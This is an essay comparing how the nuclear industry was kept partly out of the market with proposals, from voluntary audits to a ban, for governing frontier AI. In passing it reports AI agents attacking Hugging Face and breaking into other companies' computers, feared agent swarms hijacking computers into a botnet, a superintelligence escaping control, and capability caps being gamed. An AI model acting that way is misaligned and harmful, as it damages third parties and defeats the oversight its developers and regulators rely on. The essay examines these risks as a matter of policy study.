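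The United States had the only atomic bombs when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or weapons. Information about either was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The worst breaches could be punished by death.

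Even then the exclusion was incomplete. Private companies mined the uranium ore, though they could lawfully sell it only to the Commission. Many of their miners, including large numbers of Navajo men, later died of lung cancer.

In 1954 Congress rewrote the act so that private firms could own and run reactors under licence. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union and Britain were already building power stations. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the operators until 1964, when Congress let private companies own it too.

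Power companies were still reluctant, because no insurer would cover a serious accident. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy all the insurance they could get (then $60 million) and promised another $500 million from the government. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

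Operators have since replaced the government's share with a common fund. If one reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all the others must contribute, and the pool now totals roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima accident will cost the country well over $100 billion. Price-Anderson could therefore leave much of the damage from a serious accident uncovered, as with the $500 billion company and the $50 trillion disaster, though the gap is much smaller. Congress accepted weak liability and relied on licences and permanent inspectors instead. Under this arrangement, Hausman found no decline in safety after reactors began selling electricity at market prices.

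The Non-Proliferation Treaty draws a similar line internationally. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from countries that already have it.

### Contractors, customers and smugglers

Private involvement is easiest to see through Agmon's four categories.

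| | Warheads | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Reactors and ordinary fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| May one country transfer it to another? | No | Yes, with safeguards or under a defence agreement | Yes, with an export licence |
| Do countries exchange it for money or goods? | No | Occasionally | Routinely |
| Is there a competitive market? | No | No | Yes |
| Do private firms do the work? | Yes, under government contract | Yes, under contract or licence | Yes |

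The University of California has run or helped run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943. A Honeywell subsidiary has run Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, since 2017. These contractors don't own the weapons and, most importantly here, can't seek other customers for them. They can still be careless. Rockwell International made plutonium bomb cores at Rocky Flats, near Denver, until the FBI raided the plant in 1989. The company later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

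Allies have traded bomb material without a market or prices. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for highly enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. In Agmon's terms, this is commodification by barter.

Civilian uranium is sold at a market price. Kazakhstan's state uranium company, the world's largest producer, is listed on the London Stock Exchange. South Korean firms sold the United Arab Emirates four reactors in 2009. This trade sometimes helps a country develop a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by agreeing on common export rules.

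The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that banning a troublesome market can create a black one, and this happened with nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took designs for uranium centrifuges home to Pakistan. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. Libya also got warhead drawings, but it never managed to enrich uranium for a bomb and gave up its weapons program in 2003.

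### The company that bought Russia's bombs

In 1991 the physicist Thomas Neff suggested in The New York Times that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and burn it in power stations. Russia was short of money, and many people feared that smugglers would get some of its uranium. The two governments agreed in 1993 that Russia would sell 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over twenty years. Russian plants would first dilute it with about thirty times as much weaker uranium to make reactor fuel.

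Congress had just created the United States Enrichment Corporation to take over the government's two enrichment plants, and the government made it the American buyer. In July 1998 the government sold the corporation to private investors for about $1.9 billion. The sale is rare evidence of what happens when a government moves part of this industry into the market.

The corporation made its money enriching uranium, so every purchase from Russia took work away from its own plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reactor fuel sells for 100 a unit, and that one more unit costs the company 60 to enrich in its old plants or 90 to buy from Russia. The company makes 40 on its own unit and 10 on the Russian one. If the public values taking that much bomb uranium out of Russia at 50, the Russian unit brings the country a net benefit of 60, compared with 40 for the domestic one. The company will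 still prefer its own unit because nobody pays it the 50.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who advised President Bill Clinton, had opposed the sale for this reason. He later wrote that the corporation had secretly turned down a Russian offer of more uranium and had paid Russia $50 million, which he considered hush money. Within months of the sale, Russia held up deliveries because uranium prices had fallen. They had fallen partly because the company was expected to sell large stocks the government had given it. Congress voted $325 million to rescue the deal. In 1999 the company asked for about $200 million in aid and threatened to stop acting as the buyer.

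The deal survived. The company and Russia agreed on a new pricing formula in 2002, and the last shipment arrived in 2013. For much of that time former Soviet warheads supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and power companies' customers paid for most of it. The market in reactor fuel therefore helped disarmament a great deal, and the damage came from assigning the purchases to the firm that stood to lose the most from them.

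The refusal Stiglitz complains about happened before the shares were sold. The corporation was still state-owned, but it already had the wrong incentive because it had orders to behave like a business, so private ownership can't have been the whole cause. Selling the shares mainly made the problem harder to correct, since officials could no longer tell the managers to buy more. The company went bankrupt in 2014, after closing both of its plants.

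### Libertarians and the bomb in the basement

Libertarians have the hardest time explaining a ban on private nuclear weapons, because most of them think people may own whatever they like until they use it against someone. Mises Wire describes an argument by the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who imagines someone building an atomic bomb from materials he owns. Freiman argues that the usual defences of gun ownership also apply to the bomb, which would be at least as effective as a rifle against a tyrannical government. He concludes that people should argue about gun control by weighing costs and benefits, without appealing to rights.

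Murray Rothbard, who rejected Nozick's route to a state, argued in *War, Peace, and the State* (1963) that an archer or a rifleman can aim at the guilty alone, while a nuclear weapon always kills innocent people. In his view, a man whose property is stolen may chase the thief but may not bomb a building full of strangers to catch him. Rothbard concluded that using a nuclear weapon, or threatening to, is a crime against humanity whoever does it, including governments, and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the time.

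Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, made the argument depend on geography. In their theory, a weapon is legitimate wherever its owner could confine the harm to attackers, so the more crowded the place, the weaker the weapons people may own. If a thousand people lived evenly spread across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement. In a world as crowded as a packed telephone booth, even pistols would be illegal. On Earth, atom bombs would be illegal even for an art lover who only wanted to contemplate one, though he could own the empty casing.

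A nuclear power station could also kill its neighbours, but Block and Block allow it because it isn't a weapon. That is a weak answer, since someone living downwind cares about the radiation, not the owner's intent. A dismantled bomb is plainly dangerous when its trigger is an inch from the rest of the device, but Block and Block find no principled distance at which it becomes safe, and fall back on what a reasonable person would think.

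Tate Fegley and Łukasz Dominiak object that the theory leaves out property. In *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), they deny that merely having a bomb is an act of aggression. In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025), they add that possession isn't an act, and that a threat depends on what the owner does and intends. If a man displays his bomb on an empty planet and others knowingly build a city around him, they think he may keep it. Walter Block answers that a bomb in a city basement is always an imminent danger.

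Fegley and Dominiak are the more consistent libertarians, but their consistency creates a problem. Their rule permits defence only once an attack is under way or about to start, when it is too late to defend a city against a nuclear explosion. The settlers' consent doesn't help much, because their children never gave it. Rothbard faced the same difficulty. He condemned the existence of nuclear weapons but also rejected force against people who are merely dangerous, so he could call for disarmament more easily than he could justify taking Bobby's bomb away.

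### What sets the bomb apart

The case for keeping nuclear weapons out of the market is that their harm is indiscriminate, nobody could compensate for the losses, private owners have no legitimate use for them, and the fissile material they require is scarce enough to track. This case does not require a complete theory of markets. Other dangerous goods have some of these features, and the law treats them differently from nuclear weapons.

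| | Can the owner confine the harm? | Could anyone compensate the victims? | Legitimate private use | Scarce ingredient to track | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Usually | Often | Mining and building | No | Licenses sellers and users |
| Power reactor | Not in a bad accident | Up to a limit | Electricity | Yes, the fuel | Licenses owners and inspects them |
| Nerve gas | No | No | None | In part, some chemicals | Bans it for states as well |
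| Nuclear warhead | No | No | None | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Leaves it to a few states |

The Hiroshima bomb, small by later standards, killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945. American transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that figure, the deaths alone would come to about $1.8 trillion, more than the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

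People once disagreed about whether the bomb had a peaceful use. Between 1961 and 1973 the United States set off 27 explosions to see whether they could dig harbours or release natural gas, sometimes with private companies as partners. The gas was radioactive and hard to sell. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers still promise to provide peaceful explosions to other countries as cheaply as possible. If the digging had worked, there would have been commercial demand for nuclear explosives, and governments would have had to refuse customers with a real use for them.

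Block and Block write that the knowledge needed to build a bomb is widely dispersed and that the raw materials are not prohibitively expensive. They are right about the knowledge. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had produced a credible design. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

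Secrecy has failed repeatedly since 1946, but control over bomb material has mostly held, and Libya's unfinished programme is an example of both. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon. Producing it takes an enrichment plant, which is difficult to build and used to be very hard to hide, though modern centrifuges have made hiding one easier.

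### The arsenals that stayed

Three of these features apply to a government's bomb as much as to Bobby's. A state can't aim a warhead only at the guilty, can't compensate a destroyed city, and needs the same uranium. The remaining difference is that states claim a legitimate use for the bomb, deterrence, though Rothbard denied that it was legitimate.

Some of the bomb's makers wanted to exclude states as well. In March 1946 a group under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, produced a plan for the committee of Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Lilienthal's group did not trust inspection alone, because a country with a lawful enrichment plant could claim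 peaceful intentions. If no country could lawfully have such a plant, finding one would itself be a warning.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States exploded two more in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without their support. Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme, so he might well have refused better terms too.

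Keeping nuclear weapons off the market did not stop governments from racing to build them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. It still has around 12,000, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Excluding private buyers also concentrated power over the weapons. Butterick cites Langdon Winner's argument that a bomb can be held responsibly only within a rigid, centralised chain of command. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

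Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties, alliances and control of fissile material all contributed, as did some countries' own decisions to stop. South Africa, for example, dismantled the six bombs it had built.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans its members from possessing nuclear weapons, in line with Brennan and Jaworski's view that nobody should have them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

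## Whether advanced AI should be kept out of the market

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, shares some of the features that justify keeping nuclear weapons off the market. How many it shares depends on whether we mean the models that companies sell now or superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything. Superintelligence may not be far off. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in July 2026 that the leading companies were very close to AI that can outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

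### How far AI resembles the bomb

The AI accidents of 2026 did very little harm compared with a nuclear bomb. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about more capable agents that behave as badly. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of them might hijack computers across the whole internet to form a botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would cost less than the deaths at Hiroshima, if we value lives as American transport officials do. But a superintelligence that escaped control could kill everyone, which no single warhead can do.

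The evidence for the two dangers is very different, though. Physicists had a good idea of what the bomb would do, and one test in the desert confirmed it. Nobody can safely test what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes the danger very seriously, while President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

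Courts can deal with most of the harm that today's products do, since the victims survive to sue and the companies can pay. The botnet would be a harder case. OpenAI was looking for new money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so it could apparently afford a bill of $300 billion. But that valuation is the investors' guess about future sales, and they would revise it if the company's agents had just wrecked the internet. After a loss of control, there might be no courts. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can ask for a higher return to make up for a risk like that, but everyone else bears it without compensation.

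AI differs from nuclear weapons most clearly in its private uses. Translators, programmers and hospitals have many legitimate uses for AI, while private citizens have none for a warhead. Whether superintelligence has legitimate uses depends on whether anyone can control it. If nobody can, then nobody has a legitimate use for it, including governments, and it falls under Brennan and Jaworski's principle that no one may sell what no one may possess. If somebody can control it, it might cure diseases, but it might also let its owner dominate everyone else. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

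The materials for a bomb are also easier to trace than those for an AI model. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, far less than weapons uranium, so an inspector can tell them apart from a sample. AI has a narrower bottleneck in one respect, because a single Dutch company, ASML, has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. The same chips in the same building can run a model for customers in the morning and train the next one in the afternoon, and an inspector has to find out what the computers are calculating to know which they are doing.

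A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models the requirement had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in four years. A limit on chips would only delay advanced AI unless it were tightened every year.

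Thieves can also copy a finished model, because it is only a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the models than the American government has. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and a great many to run a swarm of agents, so controlling chips would remain useful even after a theft.

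Finally, atomic bombs and advanced AI differ in who owns them. In 1946 the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world, so Congress could ban private ownership without taking a bomb from anyone. In 2026 private companies own the strongest American models, and Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years. The government has to ask companies to let it see a model before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House was drafting a voluntary review for this purpose and had no plans to publish the terms.

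| | Nuclear warhead | AI on sale in 2026 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A city | Disputed; hundreds of billions of dollars within a year, on Amodei's fear | Possibly everyone |
| Could anyone compensate the victims? | No | Usually | Not after a loss of control |
| Legitimate private use | None | Many | Many if someone can control it, none otherwise |
| What inspectors can trace | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres, but hardly the finished files | Chips and data centres, before it exists |
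| Who has it | Nine states | Companies, and anyone who downloads an open model | Nobody yet |

Today's AI products are most like power reactors, which private firms may own under licence because the benefits are large and inspectors can examine the plants. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be more like nerve gas, which the law bans even states from having. If somebody could control it, it would be like a nuclear warhead, and the hard question would be whom to trust with it.

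### The argument for leaving it to the market

The Blaze's September 2026 opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* accepts that AI carries real risks and wants safer systems, but objects to governments deciding how fast anyone may work. Its main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it caused no catastrophe. The piece concludes that because earlier predictions failed, people should demand evidence for the next ones.

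The false alarm over GPT-2 is a fair point against the forecasters, but it did little harm, since OpenAI released the whole model within nine months. GPT-2 could barely write an essay, so the mistake is also weak evidence about the danger of agents that have already broken into other companies' computers. The Blaze wants Jacob Coxon to specify which decisions at his old employers endangered people and what evidence shows it. Outsiders mostly can't check such evidence unless someone gives them access, so the demand is an argument for independent evaluators.

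The Blaze also warns that foreign governments aren't bound by the First Amendment, and that an international body could limit what AI systems may say. This is a good reason to keep speech rules out of any treaty, but it has little bearing on rules about training runs or the security of model files.

Others expect the industry to solve the problem itself. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people have the willpower to work out how to scale the models safely, partly by making them open. Trump and other optimists point to civil and criminal liability for companies whose products turn out unsafe. Liability works much less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay for.

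### Support for limits inside the companies

Trump also dismissed calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. It's a good question, but industry leaders weren't the only people calling for a slowdown.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by employees of AI companies, says that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei and Meta's Zhao also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold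 (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

The signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to slow down. The signers also didn't ask anyone to take AI away from private companies.

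Schulman thought the letter would help to create common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows everybody else sees the need. That could matter because, in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms either race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. A public list of the rival's senior staff who signed is some evidence about what to expect. The letter is also evidence against a simple version of the cause view, in which owners and managers want speed and only outsiders want restraint. It fits the prisoner's dilemma much better, since the signers blame the pressure on each firm not to slow down alone.

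### From voluntary audits to a ban

The mildest option leaves every decision with the companies and adds auditors. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length, sets out four layers of protection:

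1. controls on each model during training and use, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The signers added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now there are no new legal duties, and Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A company can therefore choose an auditor it finds agreeable, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while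 David Sacks celebrated it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei was closer to the truth, because the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

Amodei's own plan, published on 30 November, would take one decision away from the companies by letting the government block unsafe models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that this power would cover training and use inside the company as well as release. Internal use matters because a model can help build its successor long before customers see it. Outside evaluators would have nearly the same access as an employee, an arrangement Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for carelessness. Companies would still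 develop and sell the models that passed.

A government agency could also extend the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. No security incident prompted its delay in training the next model, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Four waits of 90 days would add up to about a year, which in Gan's model is enough to reduce the danger considerably. The real delay would be shorter, since the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

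Critics doubt the safety tests more than the waiting periods. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could end up endorsing dangerous work. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. He also reports that the evaluators now working inside the laboratories have somewhat less access than they were promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

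Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI likes much of Amodei's plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, has a similar threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and officials would license independent organisations to assess the companies. A risk that builds up over several generations of models might never look imminent enough to meet either threshold.

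Altman and Brockman made a proposal on the same day as Amodei. They would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough and, for the first limit, that people could still monitor the model. Below the current limit, companies would compete as they do now, which Altman and Brockman want because competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They do not give a number for any limit or name an enforcer or a law.

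They would measure ability mainly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as somebody choosing between eight equally likely words, and a lower number means a better model. The nearest nuclear parallel is the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, which inspectors could check with instruments. Perplexity is a much less reliable measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could use other kinds of training to make a model far better at long tasks while holding its perplexity steady.

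A public project would go further and move the training of the most advanced models out of private companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that he would like an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026 he called for a much smaller step, an international body that would set standards for new models but not build any. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal.

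Under a full public project, firms could still make the chips, put up the buildings and sell products based on the models the project released. But the project would have to replace the private laboratories. If it only worked alongside them, it would be one more competitor, and more competitors make the race worse in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It would also be expensive. CERN's budget is under $2 billion a year, while the Goldman forecast comes to about $1.4 trillion a year, though much of that would pay for serving customers.

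Under state ownership, unlike in an international project, one government would hold the result. Venkatesh suggested public control of especially risky industries, including AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." Companies might still work as contractors, as they do at Los Alamos, and sell older or weaker models.

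At the valuations in Basu's report, $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and more than $2 trillion for Anthropic, buying those two companies alone would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. Seizing them would need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized without it. The larger problem is that a government that believes it must win the race to superintelligence would buy the laboratories to go faster. When he signed the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

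A ban on superintelligence would keep it out of the market, but it would also apply to everyone else in the country. The independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban and a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Existing products could stay on sale. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, wants to ban self-improving AI and add criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

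The ban's scope would depend heavily on how courts interpreted its definition. According to its summary, the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems able to dominate people or overthrow the government. A strict court might apply the first part to models already on sale, since they match people at many kinds of mental work, while a lenient one might exempt any model that still failed at a task children find easy.

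| Option | Who backed it | What stays in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Audits under the White House accord | Trump and six companies | Everything, including the decision to release |
| Compulsory tests and power to block | Amodei; Obernolte and Trahan in a narrower form | Models that pass |
| Agreed limits on ability | Altman and Brockman | Everything below the current limit |
| Public or international project | Hassabis in 2025; O'Neill and colleagues | Chips, construction, and products based on released models |
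| State ownership | Venkatesh, as one possibility; Aschenbrenner expected something close | Contract work and weaker models |
| Prohibition | Sanders and Casar | Existing products, and new advanced models once rules exist |

Wiblin expects Congress to start with more modest measures. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. He thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it would need in the Senate, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to make companies protect their model weights from theft, strengthen controls on chip exports and, less certainly, require shutdown switches.

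### Objections

AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so its harmful uses don't justify keeping all of it out of the market. None of the six options would exclude AI as a whole. Nuclear law separates bombs from reactor fuel, although both depend on the same physics. This kind of separation is harder with AI, because the skill that lets a model find and repair a flaw in a program also lets it use the flaw to break in. A limit on general ability would therefore remove the good uses above it as well as the bad ones, and the people who would have benefited from the good uses have a real complaint.

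Open models make exclusion even harder. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. No government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so any exclusion would have to come before release, and preferably before training. But the developers of open models learn partly from the leading companies, sometimes by training on their models' answers, so slowing the frontier would probably slow open models too.

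Rival states might carry on regardless, which is partly why Amodei rejects a pause. He doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, that would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A year's delay would use up all of it, unless China slowed too. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips while negotiating with it about safety. Mowshowitz thinks the effective lead is larger, because a Chinese company that caught up would not necessarily push much further on its own.

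The worry about a state monopoly applies most to state ownership. OpenAI's leaders cite it as a reason to keep competition, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government owner would accept few limits on its own use of AI. The worry applies much less to compulsory tests, which would leave the models with several companies, and hardly at all to a ban that also bound the government. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, sees a milder form of the problem in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Published rules, appeals to a court and more than one approved tester would help, though they would slow down a decision that might be urgent.

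Le Pogam and The Blaze both predict that the big companies would gain from regulation, while Trump predicts that strong rules would ruin them. Each could be right about a different rule. Paperwork that every developer has to file favours the largest companies, but a cap on ability would affect almost no one except the few companies near it, and would not affect a start-up making video tools. The objection that regulation helps big companies is therefore fair against badly designed licensing but weak against limits or a ban.

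### Disagreements about facts and about trust

Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly stolen or published models spread, whether followers would slow down if the leaders did, and whether inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary business. Engineers and intelligence agencies could answer these questions fairly well within a few years, and the answers would determine whether the chip-based proposals can work at all. It is harder to find out how dangerous superintelligence would be. Better methods for looking inside models would help. More incidents would also provide evidence, though nobody wants them to happen.

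Amodei thinks alignment research has become more worthwhile. He writes that slowing down for it in 2023 would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology, because the models were too simple to deceive anyone. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If it did, some disputes about what to allow would be easier to settle.

Trust in institutions matters most to people who think controlling advanced AI is possible but difficult. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero will leave AI to the market even if he distrusts the companies, and someone who is sure that nobody can control superintelligence will want to forbid it even if she trusts the government. People between them have to decide who should attempt control, and two who estimate the risk identically may disagree, one choosing a public laboratory and the other a licensed company.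 More evidence about AI wouldn't settle that disagreement, but the record of particular institutions might. It would help to know, for example, whether Anthropic supports a bill that does what Amodei's essay describes, or whether a federal agency publishes its tests and applies them to the companies that the president likes.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei says yes, the obstacle is distrust of China and the difficulty of checking compliance. If he says no, he rates the benefits of continuing higher, or the danger lower, than the people who want to stop.

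A ban on advanced AI would depend on governments, because someone would have to inspect the data centres and only a government can force a company to allow that. Even so, a ban appeals to people who trust neither companies nor governments, which may be why Steve Bannon and many left-wing critics of the industry both signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
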